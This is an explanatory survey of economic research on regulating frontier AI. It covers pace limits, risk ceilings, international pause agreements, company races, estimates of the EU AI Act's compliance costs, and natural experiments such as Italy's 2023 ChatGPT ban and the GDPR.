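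The "best possible outcome" here means best according to the regulator's beliefs. A regulator who greatly exaggerates the danger will hold back good products, and this counts as success in the model. Guerreiro and colleagues also leave out compliance costs and regulatory capture, in which regulation is bent to serve the firms it is meant to restrain. They think liability works better when developers know much more about the risks than the regulator does, the two sides mostly agree, and courts can trace harms to their source. If nobody can reverse a release, a test in their model has no value for the later decision, so the regulator must permit or forbid the product based on its first estimate.

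### Speed limits

A regulator may not know how a company learns about its own technology, or how much the company would gain from a success. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for learning from both use and the passage of time, and propose an adaptive speed limit as a rule that does well without this knowledge. The regulator caps how far the company may scale up the technology by each date and revises the cap as evidence arrives. For example, it might allow a million users this quarter and ten million next quarter if monitors find nothing wrong. Below the cap, the company can do as it likes and pays nothing.

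The regulator sets the cap at the speed it would choose if it ran the technology itself with only the information it has. If the company has no further information, it goes as fast as the cap allows, and society gets the result the regulator would have chosen. If the company goes more slowly, it has probably learned something worrying or sees an advantage in waiting for news. The model assumes that the company is more eager to expand than society is, so any reason that is good enough to slow the company is good enough for society too. Either way, the outcome is at least as good as the regulator could have achieved alone, and no other rule offers a higher guaranteed minimum.

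Of the rules that offer this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the regulator would still want to keep later, whatever happens in the meantime. This is useful because companies discount threats they expect the government to abandon.

The theorem does not determine how tight the cap should be. If the regulator thinks the technology is almost certainly safe, the right cap may be so high that it never restrains anyone. The result also concerns the worst case, so another rule might do better on average. The model has only one company, with no rival to overtake it.

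### A risk ceiling and a deadline

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, works through a numerical example of a limit on pace, starting from proposals by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In the example, a government promises to keep the hazard rate under a ceiling. The hazard rate is the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given month if it has not happened before. The government also sets a deadline, promising that no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival would need about that long to catch up with a leader that stopped.

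The example covers the period from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at nearly every mental task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months, with a 75% probability that people permanently lose control of AI. As Gan acknowledges, these inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgments, and nobody has estimated them from data.

Each company in the economic model divides its computing power among serving customers, research on more capable AI, and safety research. Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later AI model less dangerous. The hazard ceiling is 4.9% a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each. Without any safety research, the final AI model's hazard would be 57 times the ceiling. (A hazard above 100% a month means the catastrophe would come in less than a month on average.) Safety researchers would have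 to halve the hazard almost six times to meet the ceiling.

How long that takes depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Gan estimates it from another of the AI Futures Project's judgments, that strict outside control of each company's risk would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. He assumes that this control is equivalent to a 12-month pause, so a month of ordinary safety research must remove 8.3% of all later danger to produce that drop. At that rate, a company that put all its computing power into safety would need 2.9 months for each halving and 17.2 months for the whole job. It has 30 months, the 18 at full speed plus the 12 that the deadline allows. If research is less than 57% (17.2 ÷ 30) as productive as Gan estimates, no rule can keep both promises.

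That calculation leaves no computing power for building the new models, so the real requirement is higher. Gan proposes that the company spend 12 months on safety research alone and then follow its original development path a year late. The company's computing power quadruples during that year, so following that path takes an eighth of it instead of half. The rest goes to safety, and customers get nothing until month 30.

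| Lowest productivity the regulator must allow for (Gan's figure = 1) | Can it keep both promises? | Loss of services over five years | Catastrophe risk at that productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No | – | – |
| 0.57 to 0.69 | Unknown | – | – |
| 0.69 | Yes, with 12 months of safety research first | 13% | 8% |
| 1 | Yes, with 7.5 months of safety research first | 4.1% | 8% |

In the third row, safety research cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% at full speed to 8%, but customers lose 13% of what they would have received over five years. Over two years they lose 100%, which suggests how unpopular the policy would be. Gan does not assign a value to the risk, so he does not claim that the trade-off is worthwhile.

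The plan's risk of catastrophe is 8% because it keeps the hazard far below the ceiling most of the time. The ceiling alone would allow much more risk, since a company that stayed exactly at it for 30 months would run a 77% risk of catastrophe.

Many people would also reject the 75% starting risk, which is far above the 5% or 10% in the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites. A lower starting risk does not change the productivity the plan needs, because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion, but it does shrink the plan's benefit. The same proportional cut would take a 5% risk down to about 0.3%, so customers would give up the same services for a reduction of about 5 points instead of 67.

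The plan also relies on early safety research remaining useful for later models. If half the knowledge is out of date by the end, the plan needs research to be more productive than Gan's figure. If safety research achieves nothing, some slowdowns do harm. For example, a rule that sets minimum shares of computing power for safety and customers then raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the world spends longer with dangerous models without any gain in safety.

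### The cost of delay to people alive now

If AI would also save lives, as in Jones's more hopeful cases, delay might mean losing lives as well as services. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* did much to popularise worries about AI, considers the interests of people already alive.

A rough break-even calculation shows how strong this argument can be. About 60 million people die each year, out of a little over 8 billion. If AI would have prevented all those deaths, a year's delay loses 60 million lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves about 80 million lives on average. Counting only people alive today, the delay therefore saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.7 percentage points. On this count, someone who thinks the total risk of extinction is 0.5%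 should refuse to wait a year even if waiting would eliminate it.

The required reduction is smaller if AI would save fewer people. If it would prevent a tenth of all deaths, the delay needs to lower the risk by only 0.07 points. The calculation also counts all deaths equally, although most people who die in a given year are old. That is reasonable if AI would give old people many more healthy years, but otherwise it overstates the harm of waiting.

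In Gan's scenario, a year of delay lowers the risk by far more than 0.7 points, at least if losing control of AI is as bad as extinction. But if safety research makes no progress during that year, the delay doesn't lower the risk at all, and the 60 million people still die. The lives lost to delay are therefore a strong reason to reject a pause with no plan for using the time, but a much weaker objection to a short delay that researchers can use well.

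The value of a pause also depends on when it starts. Gan cites Bostrom's argument that a later pause can be worth more because stronger models may make safety research more productive, and tests it with a 12-month pause. Under Gan's usual assumptions, pausing at the start is best. If safety research triples in productivity along the way and half of the early knowledge goes out of date, the best time to begin is month 9, but this lowers risk only slightly more than an immediate pause does (48 points instead of 45). Waiting too long is worse than either, because once the current model is very dangerous, each month spent with it can add more risk than the research removes.

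Bostrom also warns about a "compute overhang", in which chips pile up during a pause and progress could be very fast once the pause ends. In Gan's scenario this is harmless, and an early pause lowers the risk slightly even if nobody learns anything, because companies pass through the dangerous stages faster afterwards. That depends on his assumption that the danger of each advance comes from its size, not its speed. If sudden advances are more dangerous than gradual ones, the overhang could cancel the benefit of the pause.

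### Losing the lead to a rival country

A country that slows its own AI companies may lose its lead to China or another rival. This is a serious objection to regulation, because a less careful rival could still cause the catastrophe the rules were meant to prevent, and the first country would have given up both growth and influence over the outcome.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) adds a second country to the model, six months behind the leader. It catches up through its own research and by absorbing the leader's discoveries, which at first account for 81% of its progress. As the gap closes there is less to absorb, so if the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up rather than six. A leading country therefore has some room to slow down, but not much. The 12-month figure is another of the AI Futures Project's judgments.

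Some domestic rules make the world less safe in this model. A monthly risk ceiling lowers the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe but raises the global chance when the follower keeps racing. The ceiling delays the leader mostly near the end of the race, which lets the follower catch up when the technology is most dangerous. Requiring companies to do their research with older models has the same effect.

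Some rules preserve the lead over rivals, however. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) examines a requirement to take computing power for safety from customer services rather than from research on new models. Every new model still arrives on its original date, but customers lose the equivalent of about two months of services during the 18-month period. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% with a lower starting risk. A year's delay reduces the risk more, but the objection about rivals doesn't apply to this requirement.

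The two countries could also agree to pause together. Gan asks when each would keep its word, given that either could cheat. Inspections have to catch cheating early enough for the other side to respond, without costing either country more than the agreement is worth to it. As computing power grows during the pause, a secret programme can reach the frontier sooner, which leaves less time to respond. The follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but less than six after two years. In Gan's example, the agreement stops being sustainable after about 19 months. It lasts about 32 months if inspections cost half as much, and never begins if they cost twice as much. Even the longest of these is shorter than the five-year pause that some of the boldest plans call for. The numbers depend on what Gan assumes each country has to gain or lose, but the more useful finding is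 that an agreement both sides can check today may be impossible to check in two years because computing power keeps growing.

### Races between companies

A race between AI companies can make regulation necessary, although the objection about rivals treats it as a reason not to regulate. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they work toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities. In the model, when the same resources are split among more companies, more goes to speed and less to safety. Above a critical market size, companies keep racing even though they would expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off, presumably because a company that drops out still faces the danger from the others.

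In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, regulation helps only "in some environments". The policies they consider include mergers, limits on resources, ways for companies to commit themselves to caution, and a careful public competitor. Limits on resources are the clearest example of a policy that can backfire. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI closer, but whether it makes AGI more or less dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below a critical size. A government that limited chips without knowing the market's position might delay AGI but make it more dangerous.

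Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh (2026) study two companies that share the risk of disaster and choose how fast to advance while the safe level of capability gradually rises. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), they find that the companies can keep racing forever when the risk is low, but not when it is high. If that is right, a speed limit adds less where the danger is severe and both companies know it, since they already have reason to hold back. They also find that a moderate pace is harder to maintain when companies can hide their capabilities, which is an argument for audits.

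In Gan's model, three racing companies get through the dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. If a common rule set the pace for all three in their joint interest, they would take 69 months and the probability would fall to 4%. Restraint by a single company achieves much less, because its rivals only partly match its slowdown. Auditing companies' safety without limiting their speed does not slow the race, though it can lower the risk if it leads to more safety work. Requiring every company to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety lowers the risk only to 54%.

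Gan sets the strength of companies' desire to win, which he doesn't observe, so that the companies in his model race at the speed he has assumed. If the starting risk is below about 12%, no value produces that speed. The model shows how a race might explain reckless speed, but it isn't evidence that real companies are in such a race. The common rule also adds 51 months of delay, while in Gan's other paper a foreign rival needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped completely. So a country could hardly adopt the 69-month pace without an international agreement, and the agreement in his example lasts only 19 months.

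### What remains to be measured

Like Jones's models, these show which assumptions matter but not what the true values are. Evidence about whether tests before release find the harms that later appear in use would help a lot in settling Gans's dispute with Acemoglu and Lensman, whereas better evidence about economic growth would not settle it. A cautious release also depends on how easily companies can withdraw a product that hospitals and schools already rely on.

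Li Gan's four papers reach compatible conclusions, but they share the same equations and most of the same inputs, so they do not confirm one another. If the AI Futures Project is badly wrong about the danger or about what safety research can do, the numbers in all four papers are wrong.

The productivity of safety research is probably the most valuable thing to measure. In Gan's scenario, if a regulator could show that it is at least as high as his figure, rather than at least 69% of it, the cost of keeping both promises would fall from 13% of five-year services to 4.1%. But productivity is hard to measure because researchers can count the flaws they have fixed in today's models without knowing how much safer the next model will be.

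## Estimates of what compliance costs

Compliance looks like the easiest cost of regulation to measure, because a firm can count the hours its staff spend on a rule. Most published figures, though, are forecasts that economists made before any firm had complied. They usually start from a simple formula:

cost of compliance = firms covered × tasks per firm × hours per task × hourly wage + outside fees.

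Economists working for California estimated the cost of a privacy rule that requires businesses to assess the risks when they handle personal data in ways that threaten privacy, for example by letting software make important decisions about people. They assumed the assessment would take each business 120 hours in the first year. They priced each hour at $56.40, the average of what a clerk, a compliance officer and a lawyer earn, so each business would pay $6,768. They didn't know how many of the 52,326 businesses under the state's privacy law the rule would cover. If it covered a quarter of them, the total would be $89 million, and if it covered them all, $354 million. The economists averaged three scenarios and reported $207 million.

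In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), a review for the free-market American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart objects to the averaging. He adds that small firms may have to hire consultants, who would charge $17,760 for the same 120 hours at $148 an hour.

### The 17% figure

The best-known estimates for AI concern the European Union's AI Act. By these estimates, compliance costs up to 17% of the cost of developing a system, or up to €400,000 for a small business. Both numbers go back to *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), which the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies prepared for the European Commission. The study covers the Commission's plans, not the law that passed.

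Renda and colleagues imagined an AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. They broke five duties into small tasks and took the time for each task from standard tables the German government uses. The time per duty ranged from 27 hours for human oversight to 113 hours for information for users, and the total was 343 hours. At €32 an hour, that is €10,977. Extra staff, security testing and data add €18,300, for a total of €29,277 a year, or 17% of the development cost.

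Experts at the study's workshops thought €32 an hour was too low for people who work on AI. Doubling everyone's pay would raise the share from 17% to 31%. The 17% could also be too high, because it is calculated as if firms did none of this work already. Renda and colleagues expected that deducting existing practice would bring the cost down to 11% by 2025, but to get this figure they assumed that firms could avoid at most half the cost, and judged how well prepared each industry was by how much data it used.

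The 17% figure is for a fairly small application. We can infer little from it about frontier models, because much of the compliance work does not grow in proportion to the cost of the model. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated that complying with a European Parliament draft of the Act would add 0.07% to 1.34% to the capital cost of building a general-purpose model. At those rates, the developer of a €100 million model would pay between €70,000 and €1.34 million.

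### From one system to €31 billion

Mueller (2021), in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. He wrote for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that is critical of the Act. The €31 billion figure was still in use in March 2026, when the head of the industry group DIGITALEUROPE published an opinion piece titled *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026).

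CEPS published a rebuttal, CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021). It argued that Mueller had probably applied the 17% to all AI investment in Europe, although the main duties cover only high-risk systems, such as software that grades students or decides who is admitted to a school. The yearly projections by Renda and colleagues support this explanation. Their upper estimates for 2021 to 2025 add up as follows:

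| What the estimate counts | Five-year total |
|---|---|
| All AI systems, with no deduction for existing practice | €31.3 billion |
| All AI systems, after the deduction | €24.2 billion |
| High-risk systems only, after the deduction | €2.4 billion |
| High-risk systems only, plus certification by outside bodies | €4.4 billion |

On the study's assumptions, the cost is €4.4 billion, which is about a seventh of the headline figure and 2.4% of projected AI investment. The assumption that 10% of systems are high-risk is also open to question. The Commission's range was 5% to 15%, which would put the cost at roughly €2.2 billion to €6.6 billion.

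A second critique came from Haataja and Bryson, in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*. They look at the cost to individual organisations and leave the effect on the whole economy for later. They argue that Mueller missed a difference between the Commission's official assessment and the study behind it. The Commission used the study as its main source but left out some categories of cost.

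One disputed cost is that of a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for developing and checking products. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Mueller counted this cost, but Commission staff thought including it was misleading because most companies that make AI systems already have such a system. The Commission's view is reasonable for a maker of medical devices but less so for a start-up. Renda and colleagues expected small firms to be less likely to have one.

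The Commission also argued that firms already make their products accurate and robust in order to sell them. Mueller told Tech Monitor that if this were true, it would undermine the need for the law. He is right that deducting what firms already do lowers the estimated benefits as well as the costs. A firm that already does everything a rule requires pays almost nothing extra, but the rule doesn't make its products safer. The benefit comes from firms that would otherwise do less, and they also bear most of the cost.

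### Why small firms pay more

Mueller's estimate of €400,000 was for a business with up to 50 employees. CEPS objected that he had probably added the highest cost of setting up a quality system (€330,000) to a year's upkeep (€71,400). But Renda and colleagues add the same two numbers themselves, and reach €401,450 for a firm with 100 employees, no existing quality system and one product. They give €319,000 for a firm with 50 employees, so by their estimate Mueller's figure is about a quarter too high for a firm of that size.

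These numbers come mainly from one specialist in medical software at Philips. Six of the eleven people who answered a survey at a workshop thought his estimates the most realistic. Renda and colleagues then assumed that about half of most set-up costs are fixed, while the rest grow with the number of staff. On this assumption, the top estimates for the first year are:

| Employees | Total cost | Cost per employee |
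|---|---|---|
| 10 | €252,000 | €25,200 |
| 50 | €319,000 | €6,400 |
| 100 | €401,000 | €4,000 |

A fixed compliance cost of $1 million is 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year, but 20% for one that earns $5 million. Established firms also have an advantage because once they have a quality system, documentation and review for a second product cost only €13,000 to €37,500. Some of the firms that Renda and colleagues interviewed said they might avoid making regulated systems. That would lower total compliance costs, but only by leaving customers with fewer products to choose from.

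### American estimates

The nearest American comparison for frontier models is a reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden's executive order. It would have required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report to the government every quarter. The department expected this to take 5,000 hours a year in total across at most 15 companies, which Rinehart calculates as 333 hours per company. If the rule had covered only five companies, the same total would have meant 1,000 hours each.

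Three industry groups called the official estimate of 5,000 hours a year far too low. Peko Wan, who runs a crypto-payments company, suggested that each company might pay $570,000 to $815,500 a year. If she was right, the rule would cost 15 companies at most about $12 million a year, and at $10 million per death avoided it would break even by preventing slightly more than one death a year. At the official estimate and $100 an hour, it would need to prevent only one death every 20 years. The dispute over hours therefore matters less than whether officials could have done anything useful with the reports.

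Rinehart believes that official forecasts are systematically too low. To test this, he asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer and estimate the hours:

| Rule (first year) | Official | ChatGPT | Claude | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California risk assessment | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 for Claude and Grok together | |
| Federal reporting | 333 | 280 | 1,140 | 380 |

This is weak evidence, and Rinehart himself describes the results as a gut check. The chatbots had never done the work, and their estimates for the federal rule differed by a factor of four. Rinehart cites research in which language models imitated 1,052 real people, but those models were given long interviews with each person, while his were given only a prompt. An answer of 1,140 hours may only reflect how people write about regulation.

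His dollar totals also look too high. He puts the ten-year cost of California's risk assessments at $4 billion to $7 billion, and that of its rules on automated decisions at $18 billion to $28 billion. Discounted at the same 2% rate, the state's yearly figures add up to only about $0.5–0.7 billion for the risk assessments and $1.9–2.9 billion for the automated-decision rules. His totals match what you get by counting the full ten-year cost once for each of the ten years, which looks like a mistake.

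None of these estimates was made for the frontier-model laws of California, New York and Illinois. California's law uses the same 10^26 threshold as the proposed federal reporting rule and also focuses on transparency, so the estimate for that rule gives a rough idea of California's paperwork costs. It doesn't include any safety work that a company takes on because it has to publish its plans.

### Costs outside the formula

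Delay can cost more than paperwork. American agencies must study the environmental effects of major projects before the projects go ahead. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* cites an official estimate that a typical study costs between $250,000 and $2 million and takes 1,675 days, or more than four and a half years. Renda and colleagues acknowledge that they did not estimate the cost of waiting for certification. If a product would benefit its users by $1 million a day, a month's delay would cost them $30 million, far more than any estimate above of a single company's compliance costs.

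Regulation also costs governments money. Renda and colleagues looked at existing agencies to judge what a European AI board might need. The EU's cybersecurity agency had a budget of about €17 million in 2019. Its medicines agency, which evaluates each new drug before sale, had 869 employees and a budget of €358 million in 2020, and fees from drug companies cover most of its budget. An AI office that reads reports would presumably be closer in size to the cybersecurity agency, and a licensing authority closer to the medicines agency.

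Frontier Economics' *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023), written for the British government, modelled a central AI regulator and, as an alternative, changes to the rules for each sector. It found that prohibiting products would reduce the value of the AI market much more than the other measures would, and that regulation could recover some of its cost if it made customers trust AI more, although the evidence on trust was limited. Frontier Economics could not quantify the harm that either approach would prevent.

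### Designs that lower the burden

Lawmakers can exempt small firms from the rules. A compute threshold does this indirectly, since training a model with 10^26 operations cost about $100 million in 2023. But computation keeps getting cheaper, so a fixed threshold gradually covers poorer firms. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, addressed this by covering only models that passed the compute threshold and also cost more than $100 million to train. However, a dangerous model would not be covered once someone could train it for less than that.

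A revenue threshold protects start-ups more directly, but it would exempt a laboratory that has billions of dollars from investors and no product to sell. Some recent proposals therefore base the threshold on a company's total spending on AI research or computation. This also covers companies that improve their models with computation after training, but it can subject a large company's harmless models to the rule while exempting a small company with one dangerous model.

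Governments can also let private organisations check compliance, so that they don't have to hire all the experts themselves. The EU already uses private certifiers for products such as medical devices. This moves the cost but may not reduce it. In the estimate by Renda and colleagues, certifying one AI system costs €23,000, of which €18,200 goes to the certifier. A certifier that depends on fees from the firms it examines also has a reason to be lenient, so the government still has to supervise it. People at the study's workshop suggested that small firms could share quality systems, or that governments could subsidise their testing, as Singapore does. Subsidies would help small firms stay in the market, but taxpayers would pay part of the cost of compliance.

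The most ambitious idea is to have AI do the compliance work. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, whose two authors say they are on opposite sides of the debate over regulation, predicts that AI agents will run safety tests, watch for incidents, write reports and answer regulators' questions. It proposes an "automatability trigger", which would let a legislature pass a rule early but bring it into force only once AI could do most of the compliance work cheaply.

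Automating compliance would help most with paperwork. AI agents can't guard a data centre, replace human testers where a rule requires them, or shorten a compulsory six-month wait. The trigger could also bring a rule into force too late, because the AI that makes compliance cheap may be the same AI that makes the rule necessary. A rule against dangerous autonomous agents, for example, would come into force only after capable agents existed. And if developers use their own models to test their other models, they could miss flaws that the models share.

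### Whether forecasts run too high or too low

*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000), by Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson, compares cost forecasts with later measurements for 28 rules, mostly American environmental and workplace safety rules. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for only three. This seems to support the view that industry and government exaggerate the cost of new rules.

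For environmental and workplace rules, forecasts of the cost per unit, such as the cost of cleaning up one factory, were too low about as often as too high. Total costs, by contrast, were often below the forecast because the rules had less effect than expected, for example because some firms did not comply. In those cases the benefits were probably smaller too. If half the firms ignore a rule on AI testing, it will cost half as much as forecast, but those firms' systems may go untested.

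Unit costs were consistently lower than forecast for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits, apparently because firms found cheaper methods that nobody had anticipated. New technology can have the same effect under other rules. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* gives the example of President Obama's Clean Power Plan, which was much cheaper to meet than predicted, largely because renewable energy kept getting cheaper.

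Later reviews also show no consistent bias. In 2005 the White House budget office reviewed 47 federal rules and concluded that agencies tended to overestimate both costs and benefits, and benefits more often. Rinehart cites a 2018 review of paperwork estimates in which the Government Accountability Office, the federal government's auditor, found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

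This record gives no good reason to adjust official cost forecasts for AI rules up or down by a standard amount. Most of the rules in it concern pollution or workplace hazards, where engineers know what equipment a firm must buy. Experts told Renda and colleagues that testing AI might cost more than the team had assumed, at least in the early years, because no common procedure existed. Automation could later lower the cost.

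### Cost-benefit analysis in American agencies

In the United States, a federal agency must publish these forecasts in a cost-benefit analysis for any rule with a large effect on the economy. In 2024 this meant $200 million or more in a single year, up from $100 million before 2023. The agency sends the draft rule and its analysis to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs in the White House, which can press for changes. Agencies withdraw about 6% of rules at this stage. The agency then publishes the draft for public comment and revises it. Opponents challenge most large rules in court, and about 30% of the challenged rules fail.

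A reporting rule that costs $12 million a year falls well below either threshold, so it would not need the full analysis. Licences or limits on pace almost certainly would. The costs of such rules can be measured in dollars, while the main benefit is a lower chance of a disaster whose probability nobody knows, so a reviewer who looks only at the numbers will see mostly costs. Presidents can also make new rules harder to adopt, as President Trump did in January 2025 when he ordered agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal for every new one they propose.

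However, agencies may describe a benefit in words if they explain why they cannot quantify it, and they can use break-even analysis. A federal court accepted a data-collection rule meant to help avert financial crises even though the agency had described its benefits only in words. Cass Sunstein, who once ran the White House office, has suggested that even a rule costing $600 million could survive on that basis. Judges usually ask whether the agency gave a reason for its choices, not whether they would have made the same ones.

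A careful analysis can therefore protect an AI rule in court, and it may lead the agency to a cheaper design. But agencies often write the analysis after they have settled on the rule, and some analyses contain only a few pages of general discussion.

Opponents of an AI rule may have more success arguing that the agency lacks the power to make it. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, and most of the laws agencies would rely on predate frontier models. Congress could settle the matter by giving an agency explicit authority or by writing the requirements into law itself, which needs no cost-benefit analysis.

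## Natural experiments with bans, privacy law and product approval

Most compliance figures are forecasts, but natural experiments measure what happened after a rule took effect. One for AI began in Italy at the end of March 2023, when the country's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT without warning while neighbouring countries left it available. Italian users regained access four weeks later.

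Comparing Italy before and after the ban would not be enough, because the ban began a week before Easter, when work slows down across Europe. Economists therefore subtract the change in places without the ban:

effect of the ban = change in Italy − change in the comparison countries.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, applied this method, called difference in differences, to programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They measured a programmer's chance of releasing a finished version of software on a given day. Among programmers who listed a company or other organisation on their profile, this chance averaged 2.4%. The table compares the first two working days of the ban with the same weekdays a week earlier.

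| Programmers | Change in the daily chance of a release |
|---|---|
| Italy | −1.0 percentage points |
| Austria and France | +0.2 percentage points |
| Difference | −1.2 percentage points |

A drop of 1.2 points is half of 2.4%, so the paper reports that output fell by around 50%.

The calculation assumes that without the ban, the chance of a release would have risen by 0.2 points in Italy too. Nobody can observe this directly, but researchers can check whether the two groups followed the same trend before the ban, and whether the method finds no effect in a week without a ban.

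### Italy's month without ChatGPT

The 50% figure covers only one kind of activity, in one group of programmers, over two days. The group's total activity on GitHub did not change measurably, and neither did releases by programmers who listed no organisation. The published figures also imply a wide margin of error, from a fall of about 10% to one of about 90%.

A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) replaced their paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, a larger study of more than 36,000 programmers in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. They found no significant effect on overall output. Their main measure was the chance that a programmer did any productive work on GitHub on a given day, and their estimates make a fall of more than about 4% unlikely. Programmers did close about a third fewer issues, which are the bug reports and requests attached to a project.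 But less experienced programmers, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, produced more without ChatGPT. In the first two working days, they were about 10% more likely to do some productive work, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes.

One explanation is that ChatGPT's code contained mistakes that beginners could not spot. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which 52% of its answers to 517 programming questions were wrong. They also say that ChatGPT may have been a distraction. The result applies to ChatGPT as it was in early 2023. AI has since become far better at programming, so the same ban would probably do much more harm today.

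Many Italians also got around the ban. On its first working day, Google searches for virtual private networks, which make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale. Over the week, the number of people using hidden entry points to Tor, an anonymity network, rose by about 9%. Programmers could also keep using GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that the ban didn't cover. An effective ban on every AI tool would have cost more. But a ban that people can easily evade also protects less privacy, so this ban's cost was low partly because the ban was weak.

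Share prices suggest a much larger effect. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, compared 228 listed Italian companies with 228 similar ones elsewhere in the European Union and in Britain. They counted companies in information and professional services as highly exposed, because ChatGPT can help with many of their staff's tasks. During the ban, shares in exposed companies did 4.7% better than shares in other companies outside Italy, but about 4% worse in Italy. The estimated effect is the difference, 8.7 points. Shares in small and young companies also lost about 7% relative to those in large and old ones.

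Lost work alone can't explain such a large drop. If investors value a company at 15 times its yearly profit, losing a month's profit should reduce its value by only about 0.6%. Investors may have feared a longer ban or stricter rules later. Bertomeu and colleagues found no notable recovery in the two months after ChatGPT returned, and suggest lasting uncertainty about regulation as a reason. Other news may also have hurt Italian technology companies that month, which is a risk in any study of one country and one event.

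The Italian market as a whole did not move significantly, so the 8.7% is a loss relative to other companies, and we can't multiply it by the size of the economy to get the cost of the ban. Some established companies may have gained because the ban held back new competitors. The journal version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), focuses on financial analysts instead. It reports that analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies, and that forecasts became less accurate.

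To get Italy's ban lifted, OpenAI introduced age checks to keep out children under 13 and let people object to the use of their personal data in training. None of these papers estimates the value of those changes to Italy.

### What privacy law did to investment, apps and websites

Italy based its ban on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union began to enforce in May 2018. The law requires firms to get informed consent for much of the data they collect, and to let people see, correct and erase their data. Fines can reach 4% of a firm's global revenue. Much of the law consists of broad principles, so firms at first had to guess how regulators would apply them. Firms would face the same uncertainty under many proposals to regulate AI.

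The best-known cost estimate concerns venture capital. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared deals in European and American technology start-ups. They estimated a 17.6% reduction in the number of European deals four months after enforcement began. The journal version, Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, covers several years and finds much smaller effects between the law's adoption in 2016 and its enforcement in 2018. After enforcement, European start-ups made 26.1% fewer deals a month relative to American ones, according to the publisher's press release, *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (INFORMS, 2021). The drop was about 31% for start-ups that depended heavily on data, and larger in the first six months than in the next six.

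Part of the measured drop may be investment that moved from Europe to America. If each had 100 deals a month and the law moved ten of Europe's to America, Europe's deals would fall by 10% and America's would rise by 10%. The method would then estimate an effect of −20%, twice Europe's actual loss, even though the total number of deals had not changed. Jia and colleagues found a similar drop relative to countries outside Europe and America, but investors could have moved money there too.

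Their later work makes the concern more serious. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that investors shifted toward start-ups closer to home. The number of European deals led by American investors fell by 20.6% relative to deals in American start-ups. Deals by European investors fell by 13%, which was not statistically significant. The loss of investment is a concern for Europe whether the money vanished or moved, but whether the law made the world poorer depends on which happened.

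Jia and colleagues drew the related lesson in *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment* (2021) that if capital flows to countries with lax rules, each country may have a reason to keep its own rules lax, even if all of them would be better off with a common strict one. The 2018 and 2025 papers disclose support from Data Catalyst, a data policy group. This doesn't justify dismissing them, but their result would be more convincing if researchers with other funding found it too.

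In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. Using an economic model of the app market, they estimated that the law reduced consumers' benefit from apps by about a third in the long run.

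The paper's weakness is that it has no comparison group. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) pointed this out, adding that the paper leaves out a key variable and that other changes in the Play Store may explain the exits better. They think it probably overestimates the effect on exits. A good comparison group is hard to find because most apps are available in Europe and elsewhere at once. The loss to consumers also depends on whether the missing apps would have been good. Janßen and colleagues use their model to estimate this, since no one can observe an app that was never written.

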